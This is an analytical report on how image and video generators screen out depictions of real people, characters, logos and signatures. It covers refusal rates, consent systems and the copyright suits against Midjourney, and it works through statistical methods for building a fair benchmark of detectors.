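The refusal rates may be higher than they would be for everyday prompts, because a language model wrote the descriptions and many prompts included details a guardrail could pick up, such as a character's franchise. The occurrence rates depend on a detector that makes a fair number of mistakes, as described earlier. All the rates are from March 2026, a month before OpenAI introduced Images 2.0.

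### Which check refused?

The researchers received only a general content-moderation code when a service refused a prompt. Nano Banana did not return even that, so they counted its "unknown" errors as refusals. Some refusals might have come from filters for nudity or violence, though the researchers consider this unlikely because they found nothing overtly explicit in their prompts.

Suppose one service blocks 80 of 100 prompts because they contain names on a list, while another has no list but generates all 100 pictures and withholds 80 of them. Both refuse 80% of the prompts and show the user the same error message, but only the second has recognized anything in a picture. The first has only matched text in the prompts, so its refusals are no evidence that it could recognize Batman in a picture.

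Titan refused 29% of 30-word descriptions and 42% of 60-word ones. None of these descriptions contained a name, so a list of blocked names cannot explain the refusals. Some other check must have flagged the description or the finished picture. The longer descriptions may have given a prompt classifier more clues, or produced pictures that an output check could recognize more easily. Hoag and colleagues suggest that the strictest services combine lists of names with image classifiers, but their evidence is indirect and cannot confirm this.

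The company could measure how much of the protection comes from recognizing pictures by turning off one check at a time, or by running each check separately on the same pictures, as OpenAI did for Images 2.0. Outsiders could see this too if the company published separate results for people, characters and logos.

### Public figures and consent

OpenAI's rules for still images focus on how a real person is depicted. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI says its policies forbid convincing deepfakes, including political, sexual or otherwise sensitive images of real people. Its rules for video were stricter when it launched Sora 2 in September 2025. Sora 2 did not make videos of public figures from text, and it blocked videos of other real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameos, later renamed characters.

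In Sora, a character included the user's appearance and voice. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users decided who could use their character and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete every video that featured it, including other people's drafts. When someone selected a character, the selection identified the person to be shown, so Sora only had to check that person's permission. To block depictions of anyone else, it still had to detect that a face belonged to a real person.

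By March 2026 users could also upload photographs of family and friends if they declared that the people in them had consented. OpenAI could not tell from a photograph whether the declaration was true, so it relied on users' honesty. It partly compensated by applying stricter limits to videos made from these photographs than to videos of characters.

Sora scanned transcripts of the generated speech, but a transcript contains only the words, so that check alone could not detect an imitation of an actor's voice reading a weather forecast. OpenAI also said that Sora blocked attempts to generate music that imitated living artists or existing works, but gave no error rate.

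Sora has been unavailable since OpenAI closed it on April 26, 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), so the consent system ran for about seven months. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company planned to bring it back.

Google says it has guardrails for celebrities on both prompts and pictures, according to Hoag and colleagues. In their test, however, Imagen 3 and 4 refused at most 4% of celebrity descriptions of any kind, and Imagen 4 produced a recognizable celebrity for 11–20% of them. Nano Banana, also from Google, refused more than a third of the celebrity descriptions written in full sentences. Users may therefore learn little from a company's general policy about what a particular model will do.

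Meta faced complaints about likenesses in July 2026, after it released an image generator called Muse. The Hollywood talent agency CAA said it had raised concerns on behalf of its clients (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). It argued that AI models should not use anyone's name, image, voice or creative work without "clear, documented consent".

CAA's demand is much broader than a ban on deceptive or sexual pictures, because it would also cover a flattering portrait. To enforce it for outputs, Meta would have to either recognize everyone who had not consented, including private people, or block every realistic face except those of people who had.

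### A monster, news brands and signatures

Press reports from late 2026 give examples of what current services let through, but don't show how often this happens. Axel Scheffler, the illustrator of the children's book *The Gruffalo*, said he was "seriously considering" suing AI companies after seeing generated pictures that placed its monster in Silicon Valley and at Oktoberfest. TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies* describes his complaint and a reporter's November test of whether ChatGPT and Gemini would recreate his characters.

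A reporter's test can show that a guardrail fails on some prompts, but a few prompts can't show how often it fails. Even if a service refused them all, it might only be blocking prompts that contain the name "Gruffalo", without being able to recognize the character in an image.

In August 2026 Notebookcheck reported on a test of whether chatbots would imitate news brands. ChatGPT reproduced the branding of the German outlets Tagesschau, Bild and CORRECTIV, but not that of the New York Times or the BBC. Meta AI produced output in only one case, and refused to include the false claim the testers wanted. Microsoft's Copilot imitated Tagesschau but always added a small "AI-Generated" label.

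OpenAI did not explain why its safeguards treated the outlets differently. They may rely on a list of brands that covers English-language outlets better. The Sony AI comparison would not have revealed such a difference, because it grouped European and North American subjects together.

*Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (May, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has also added real cartoonists' signatures to fake New Yorker cartoons. One cartoon, of Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds, had Brendan Loper's signature, "BLOPER", in the corner. A detector built for faces, characters and logos would probably miss a signature.

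Signatures should be easier to check than style. A vision-language model can read the letters and compare them with a list of working cartoonists, and even an unfamiliar signature on a newly generated picture is suspicious. A signature could also mislead people more than an imitated style, because it identifies the cartoon's supposed artist. OpenAI's rule about living artists, described earlier, concerned requests for a style, so it might not cover a signature the user never asked for.

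### The suits against Midjourney

Hollywood studios' lawsuits against Midjourney and the video company MiniMax may affect how much companies have to block. The studios filed one suit in June 2025 and two more that September. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) explains that these suits focus on what the services produce, whereas most earlier suits against AI developers focused on training. The studios also allege that the companies copied their works for training.

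Both sides in the combined Midjourney case were still exchanging evidence in autumn 2026. In June, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to provide some information about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The protocol for Midjourney's training data, approved on September 29, covers its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. PayAuthors reports that Midjourney must also provide captions and any embeddings it kept, and that a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing.

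The studios' experts could use the embeddings to search for pictures similar to a known picture of Batman. This would help show what the models were trained on, but measuring how often users receive a recognizable Batman would require records of users' prompts and the resulting pictures.

In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to reject the studios' claim of contributory infringement, which would make the company liable for helping its users infringe. Midjourney relied on *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court ruling from March that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copying. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already used the same strategy successfully.

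Midjourney argued that a service is not liable merely because some people use it to infringe, and that the studios had not accused it of encouraging infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied that the Supreme Court's ruling does not rule out claims of intentionally promoting infringement, Law360 reports. The court had not decided Midjourney's motion for judgment by mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the studios can still argue that the company itself infringes when its service makes the pictures.

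The case could also affect whether companies want to build detectors. Warner Bros. Discovery argues in its complaint that Midjourney's alleged temporary block on animating the studio's characters proves the company recognized infringement. If that argument succeeds, a company that installs a character detector and later loosens it will create evidence against itself, and a company that never installs one may seem safer. But Warner Bros. Discovery also claims that Midjourney itself infringes, and avoiding detectors would help less against that claim because direct infringement under American copyright law does not require knowledge.

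## How should these judgments be benchmarked?

Published results do not show which of these detectors is best, because researchers have tested them on different subjects, with different labels and different shares of pictures that show no specific real person or protected work. A shared benchmark would standardize all three. The labels are the hardest part, since someone has to decide whether a picture shows Batman before anyone can say that a detector got it wrong.

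### Whose judgment counts

People can judge a picture from memory or by comparing it with a reference. In the test by Xu, Wang and colleagues, the raters all knew the characters and relied on memory. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed raters a real photograph beside a generated picture and asked how similar the two faces were on a five-point scale. Comparison works even for people the raters have never heard of, but it may make raters notice resemblances they would otherwise have missed. A benchmark could ask raters who the picture shows, then show them the reference and ask again. The first question is useless for a private person, such as a schoolteacher, unless some of the raters know that person.

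If each rater is right about 85% of pictures and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 93.9% of the time with three raters, 97.3% with five and 99.4% with nine. An odd number of raters avoids ties. In practice, raters' mistakes are not independent, because all nine may be unfamiliar with the same obscure character.

Three raters are enough for most images. *NegT2IBench* (2026), which tests whether image generators follow prompts that include negations, had 36 people label 600 images, with three raters per image. All three agreed on 84.9% of the statements they judged. A benchmark could start with three raters and add more only where they disagree.

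The same study shows how a comparison between detectors and people can mislead. The researchers scored each person against the other two raters, but scored automated evaluators against the majority of all three, which is a less noisy standard. They point out that an evaluator that beats the human score is therefore not necessarily more reliable than a person.

Raw agreement can also mislead if most pictures get the same answer. In this invented example, raters A and B judge two sets of 100 pictures.

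| | Balanced set | Mostly innocent set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 5 |
| Only A says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only B says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no | 40 | 75 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the second set, each rater says yes to 15 pictures and no to 85. Two people who answered at random in those proportions would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5% of the pictures. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745) = 0.22, even though the raters agree on 80% of the pictures, as they did in the first set.

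In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), for example, two annotators agreed on 95.6% of labels in one task and 89.6% in another, with kappas of 0.776 and 0.719. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement in the first task and 63% in the second.

Because kappa depends on the mix of pictures, a benchmark should publish the four counts as well. It should also publish the votes on each picture, because a detector that disagrees with all eleven people has almost certainly made a mistake, which is much less clear when the vote was six to five.

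Face recognition scores should not replace human labels. Alper and colleagues compared these scores with nine human ratings for each of 100 celebrities. The correlation was 0.74 for white celebrities and 0.36 for Asian ones, and 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women. With about 25 people in each racial group, even the gap between white and Asian celebrities is only borderline significant. But if it is real, a benchmark labeled with face recognition scores would be less accurate for some groups than others.

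### What existing benchmarks cover

| Benchmark | Subjects | Hard negatives | Human labels | Additional subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 50 characters | Not by design | 200 images, six raters | 50 famous characters |
| Xu, Wang and colleagues | 5 characters | Yes, made with negative prompts | 1,000 images, with ten raters for the 50 hardest | None |
| Jin and colleagues | Over 100 characters | Some, made with negative prompts | Over 7,000 images | 50 famous characters |
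| Hoag and colleagues | 201 celebrities, characters and logos | Failed generations and search results | 14,809 images | None |
| Alper and colleagues | 1,269 people | Invented similar names | 100 people, nine ratings each | None, but many obscure people |

None of these benchmarks has a separate category for parodies, and only one includes logos. Hoag and colleagues also list an earlier benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that contains 203 cartoon characters and 200 company logos. Xu and colleagues' text pairs do not test whether a model recognizes protected text in its own output.

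Alper and colleagues have the best coverage of obscure subjects. They used Wikipedia page views to sample people fairly evenly across levels of fame, from Shakira to people whose pages get very few views. The sample is still racially unbalanced, with 938 white people and 73 Black people.

They also changed each name slightly, so that Jodie Foster became Jolie Fuster, to test which people a generator knows. A generator that has learned someone's face should draw nearly the same face each time, while an invented name should produce a variety of plausible faces. If *e*ᵢ is the face embedding of picture *i* and *ē* is the average over *k* pictures, the spread is

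δ = (1/*k*) Σ ‖*e*ᵢ − *ē*‖²

The researchers made four pictures for each name and combined a measure of how much the pictures varied with a measure of how generic their average face was. Across four generators, the combined score separated real names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.86. For the least famous tenth of people, the AUC was only 0.41 to 0.56, about chance, presumably because the generators had never learned their faces.

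A benchmark needs human raters to compare generated pictures with reference photographs, because a generator given an obscure person's name often draws a face that isn't theirs. If the benchmark counted that picture as a depiction of the person, a detector that correctly found no match would lose points. The spread in the raters' judgments can also help researchers choose names worth testing.

Making good hard negatives also takes human work. *Same or Not?* (2025), a study of whether models can tell similar objects apart, used similarity scores to shortlist candidates, and people then rejected the pairs that were too easy. The study also generated lookalikes, but these tended to get details such as texture, part shapes and brand text wrong. A detector could learn to spot those errors instead of what distinguishes Mario from another plumber, so lookalikes should come from several sources,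 including human artists.

### Scores that a useless detector can match

If a share π of the pictures are positive, a detector that flags every picture has an F1 of

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Flagging every picture gives an F1 score of 18% if a tenth of the pictures are positive, 67% if half are, and 95% if nine-tenths are. An F1 of 90% could therefore be excellent or worse than flagging everything, depending on the share of positives. Every results table should include a row for flagging everything and, if the table reports accuracy, another for flagging nothing.

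A better summary is Youden's *J*, which uses specificity, the share of innocent outputs that the detector correctly leaves unflagged:

*J* = recall + specificity − 1

*J* is 0 for a detector that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses at random, and 1 for a perfect detector. Unlike F1, it doesn't change with the share of positives. The detector that Hoag and colleagues chose had a recall of about 0.86 and a specificity of about 0.52 on their test set, so its *J* was 0.38.

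### How little a small test proves

The video detector described earlier wrongly flagged none of 112 innocent videos. If its actual false positive rate were *f*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *f*)^112, which is about 5% when *f* is 2.7%. The 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is therefore about 2.7%. In general, after *n* trials with no errors, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

If one video in a thousand showed a protected subject, this detector's precision could be anywhere from about 4% to 100%. To show that its false positive rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 videos that show no protected subject and get no false positives.

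Even the 2.7% assumes that the videos are independent, but the comparison videos showed only 50 fictional subjects. If the detector tended to get a subject's videos all right or all wrong, the effective sample size would be closer to 50 than to 112, and the limit would be about 6%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in comments on 82 scientific papers, and estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole papers instead of individual pairs of comments. A benchmark for detectors should likewise resample whole characters or people.

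### Correcting for the detector's own errors

When researchers use a detector to count how often a generator draws recognizable subjects, the detector's errors distort the count. If the true rate is θ, the share of pictures it flags is

observed rate = recall × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts the correct flags and the second the wrong ones. Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

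Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI models that grade other models' outputs. For instance, if a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 20% of pictures, the true rate is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that researchers have to estimate recall and specificity from human-labeled examples.

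The correction fails for Hoag and colleagues' detector. If it flagged 40% of a generator's pictures, the formula would give

(0.40 + 0.52 − 1) / (0.86 + 0.52 − 1) = −0.08 / 0.38 = −21%

With a specificity of 0.52, the detector would flag 48% of pictures even if none showed a recognizable subject, and more if some did. But it flagged only 34%, 35% and 44% of the pictures from the three open generators, which refused no prompts. Correcting these figures for the detector's error rates on the test set would give negative rates of recognizable subjects, which is impossible, so those error rates cannot hold for these pictures.

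*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets the corrected rate to zero when the observed rate is too low for the formula. Here, that would mean the generators never drew a recognizable subject, which is plainly false. The table shows how much the corrected rate depends on the unknown false positive rate, assuming that recall is still 0.86 and the detector flags 40% of the pictures.

| False positive rate on the generated pictures | True rate |
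|---|---|
| 0% | 47% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 40% | 0% |

A detector can also make two generators look different when they are equally likely to depict a recognizable subject. Suppose 30% of each generator's pictures show one, and the detector's recall is 0.86 for both. If it wrongly flags 10% of the first generator's other pictures and 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second draws more near-misses, it will flag about 33% and 40% of their pictures. Correcting both results with the first generator's error rates gives 30% and 39%, which makes the false difference larger.

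*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that errors of this kind grow in proportion to 1/*J*. Fiedler compared two language models on academic questions, using other models to grade their answers. In biology, one grader's *J* was 0.18 for the first model's answers and 0.53 for the second's. Assuming that a grader has the same error rates for both models could reverse the result of the comparison and still make it appear highly certain.

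Only human labels on the generated pictures themselves can settle the true rate. Hoag and colleagues did not collect any for the pictures in their comparison, and they leave a larger labelling effort to future work. People wouldn't have to label every picture. Fiedler's simulations favour a method that labels a sample from each model and uses the automated results to refine the estimate:

true rate ≈ human rate in sample + λ × (detector rate overall − detector rate in sample)

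Here λ sets how much weight the detector gets. Suppose people find recognizable subjects in 31% of a random sample, while the detector flags 42% of that same sample and 40% of all the pictures. With λ at 1, the estimate is 31 + (40 − 42) = 29%.

Labelling 400 pictures from each of fourteen generators would take only about 47 hours of rater time, with three raters per picture and ten seconds per judgment. At a true rate of 30%, the human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points for each generator.

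### A proposed protocol

A benchmark should report each kind of recognition separately, because a detector that is excellent at one may be useless at another.

| Track | What raters decide | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | Does the output reproduce part of this work? | Other photographs of the same landmark |
| People | Does it show this person? | Siblings, lookalikes and blended faces |
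| Characters | Does it show this character? | Generic heroes in similar costumes |
| Logos | Does it contain this company's logo? | Similar shapes and invented brands |
| Style | Does it closely imitate this artist? | Other artists from the same movement |

Each track should include famous subjects, obscure subjects with a reference in the gallery, and subjects the organizers deliberately leave out of the gallery. A face recognizer should return no match for someone who isn't in the gallery, even if the picture is a perfect likeness. A vision-language model may still be able to name that person, so organizers should test it with and without reference pictures.

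The main test should give the detector only the output. A second test could also include the prompt, to show whether the prompt helps the detector or merely suggests an answer.

Parodies need two labels. If a cartoon clearly shows Mario, the benchmark should count a detector that identifies him as correct. When testing a complete guardrail, organizers should separately report how many parodies it blocks. They should also report error rates by the sex, age and region of the people shown, along with the number of pictures used to calculate each rate.

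Test sets rich in protected subjects are efficient for measuring recall but are a poor guide to ordinary use. To measure false positives, organizers could generate a million pictures from a random sample of real users' prompts, run the detector on all of them, and have people check only the flagged ones. In the earlier worked example, people would check 10,940 pictures, which would take about 91 hours. This method measures recall poorly because missed depictions are so rare among the unflagged pictures. The detector in that example missed 50 among 989,060, so checking 10,000 of those at random would find even one at most about half the time. Organizers would have to combine recall from the test set rich in protected subjects with the false positive rate from the random sample, then report precision at several base rates, such as one in ten, one in a thousand and one in 100,000.

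Services weigh errors differently, so the benchmark should also plot recall against the false positive rate at every threshold and report recall at a few fixed rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. For a model that answers yes or no, organizers can often use the probability it assigns to "yes" as a score. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, even 100,000 negative test images would produce only about ten errors, so that part of the curve would be imprecise.

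Detectors should be able to answer "unsure", which a service could treat as a request for human review. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a miss, 1 for a wrongful block and 0.3 for a review. If a picture has probability *p* of showing a protected subject, the expected penalty is 10*p* for allowing it and 1 − *p* for blocking it. Review has the lowest expected penalty when *p* is between 3% and 70%. The benchmark should report how often a detector abstains alongside its errors on the pictures it does judge, since otherwise a detector could get a perfect score by judging only the easiest pictures. It should also record refusals to name a person separately from wrong answers.

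Most of the test pictures should stay private, as developers could otherwise train on them. Organizers can run downloadable detectors on their own computers, but testing an online-only model means sending the pictures to its developer. Organizers would therefore need new pictures for each round, including some from new generators. Reusing a small part of the old set would help show whether higher scores come from better models or an easier test.

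### Objections to such a benchmark

People may object to being included in a benchmark without their agreement. Alper and colleagues did not have explicit consent from the people in theirs. They argue that everyone included is a public figure by Wikipedia's standards, that the photographs have open licences, and that the research is meant to protect privacy. They also offer to remove anyone who asks. These safeguards are reasonable, but an open licence usually comes from the photographer, not the person in the picture. The safeguards also don't help with private people, for whom recognition is hardest.

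To test recognition of private people, organizers could recruit and pay volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory did for its police tests. The volunteers would have to agree specifically to generated pictures of themselves, and their friends or colleagues could rate the pictures. Using invented people would avoid the consent problem, but no raters would know them personally.

Storing faces creates further risks. A benchmark needs reference photographs, and reporting results by group requires recording each person's sex, age and background. One institution could hold this data, delete the embeddings after each test and publish only totals. Alper and colleagues released their photographs and names but kept the race and gender labels private. They also warn that someone could use their method to learn whose faces a generator has memorized and then make fake pictures of those people. That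 is a good reason not to publish results for individuals.

Xu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels rest on common sense and consensus, and do not fully account for legal thresholds, which differ between countries. This is an advantage for a recognition benchmark, because whether a picture shows Batman does not depend on the country. Lawyers from particular countries could add separate legal labels for a small set of pictures, with the date and the intended use, since the law and the facts can both change. These labels should not be averaged across countries, because the result would not match any country's law.

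Developers may also train their detectors to do well on the benchmark without making them better in general. Keeping the test pictures private reduces this problem but does not remove it, because developers can learn about the test from repeated scores. If a developer can submit 100 versions and publish the best one, part of that version's lead will be luck. Organizers could limit the number of submissions and calculate the final scores on pictures they have never used before. A developer could still concentrate on the characters most likely to appear, so organizers should also change the subjects each round and keep the next list secret.
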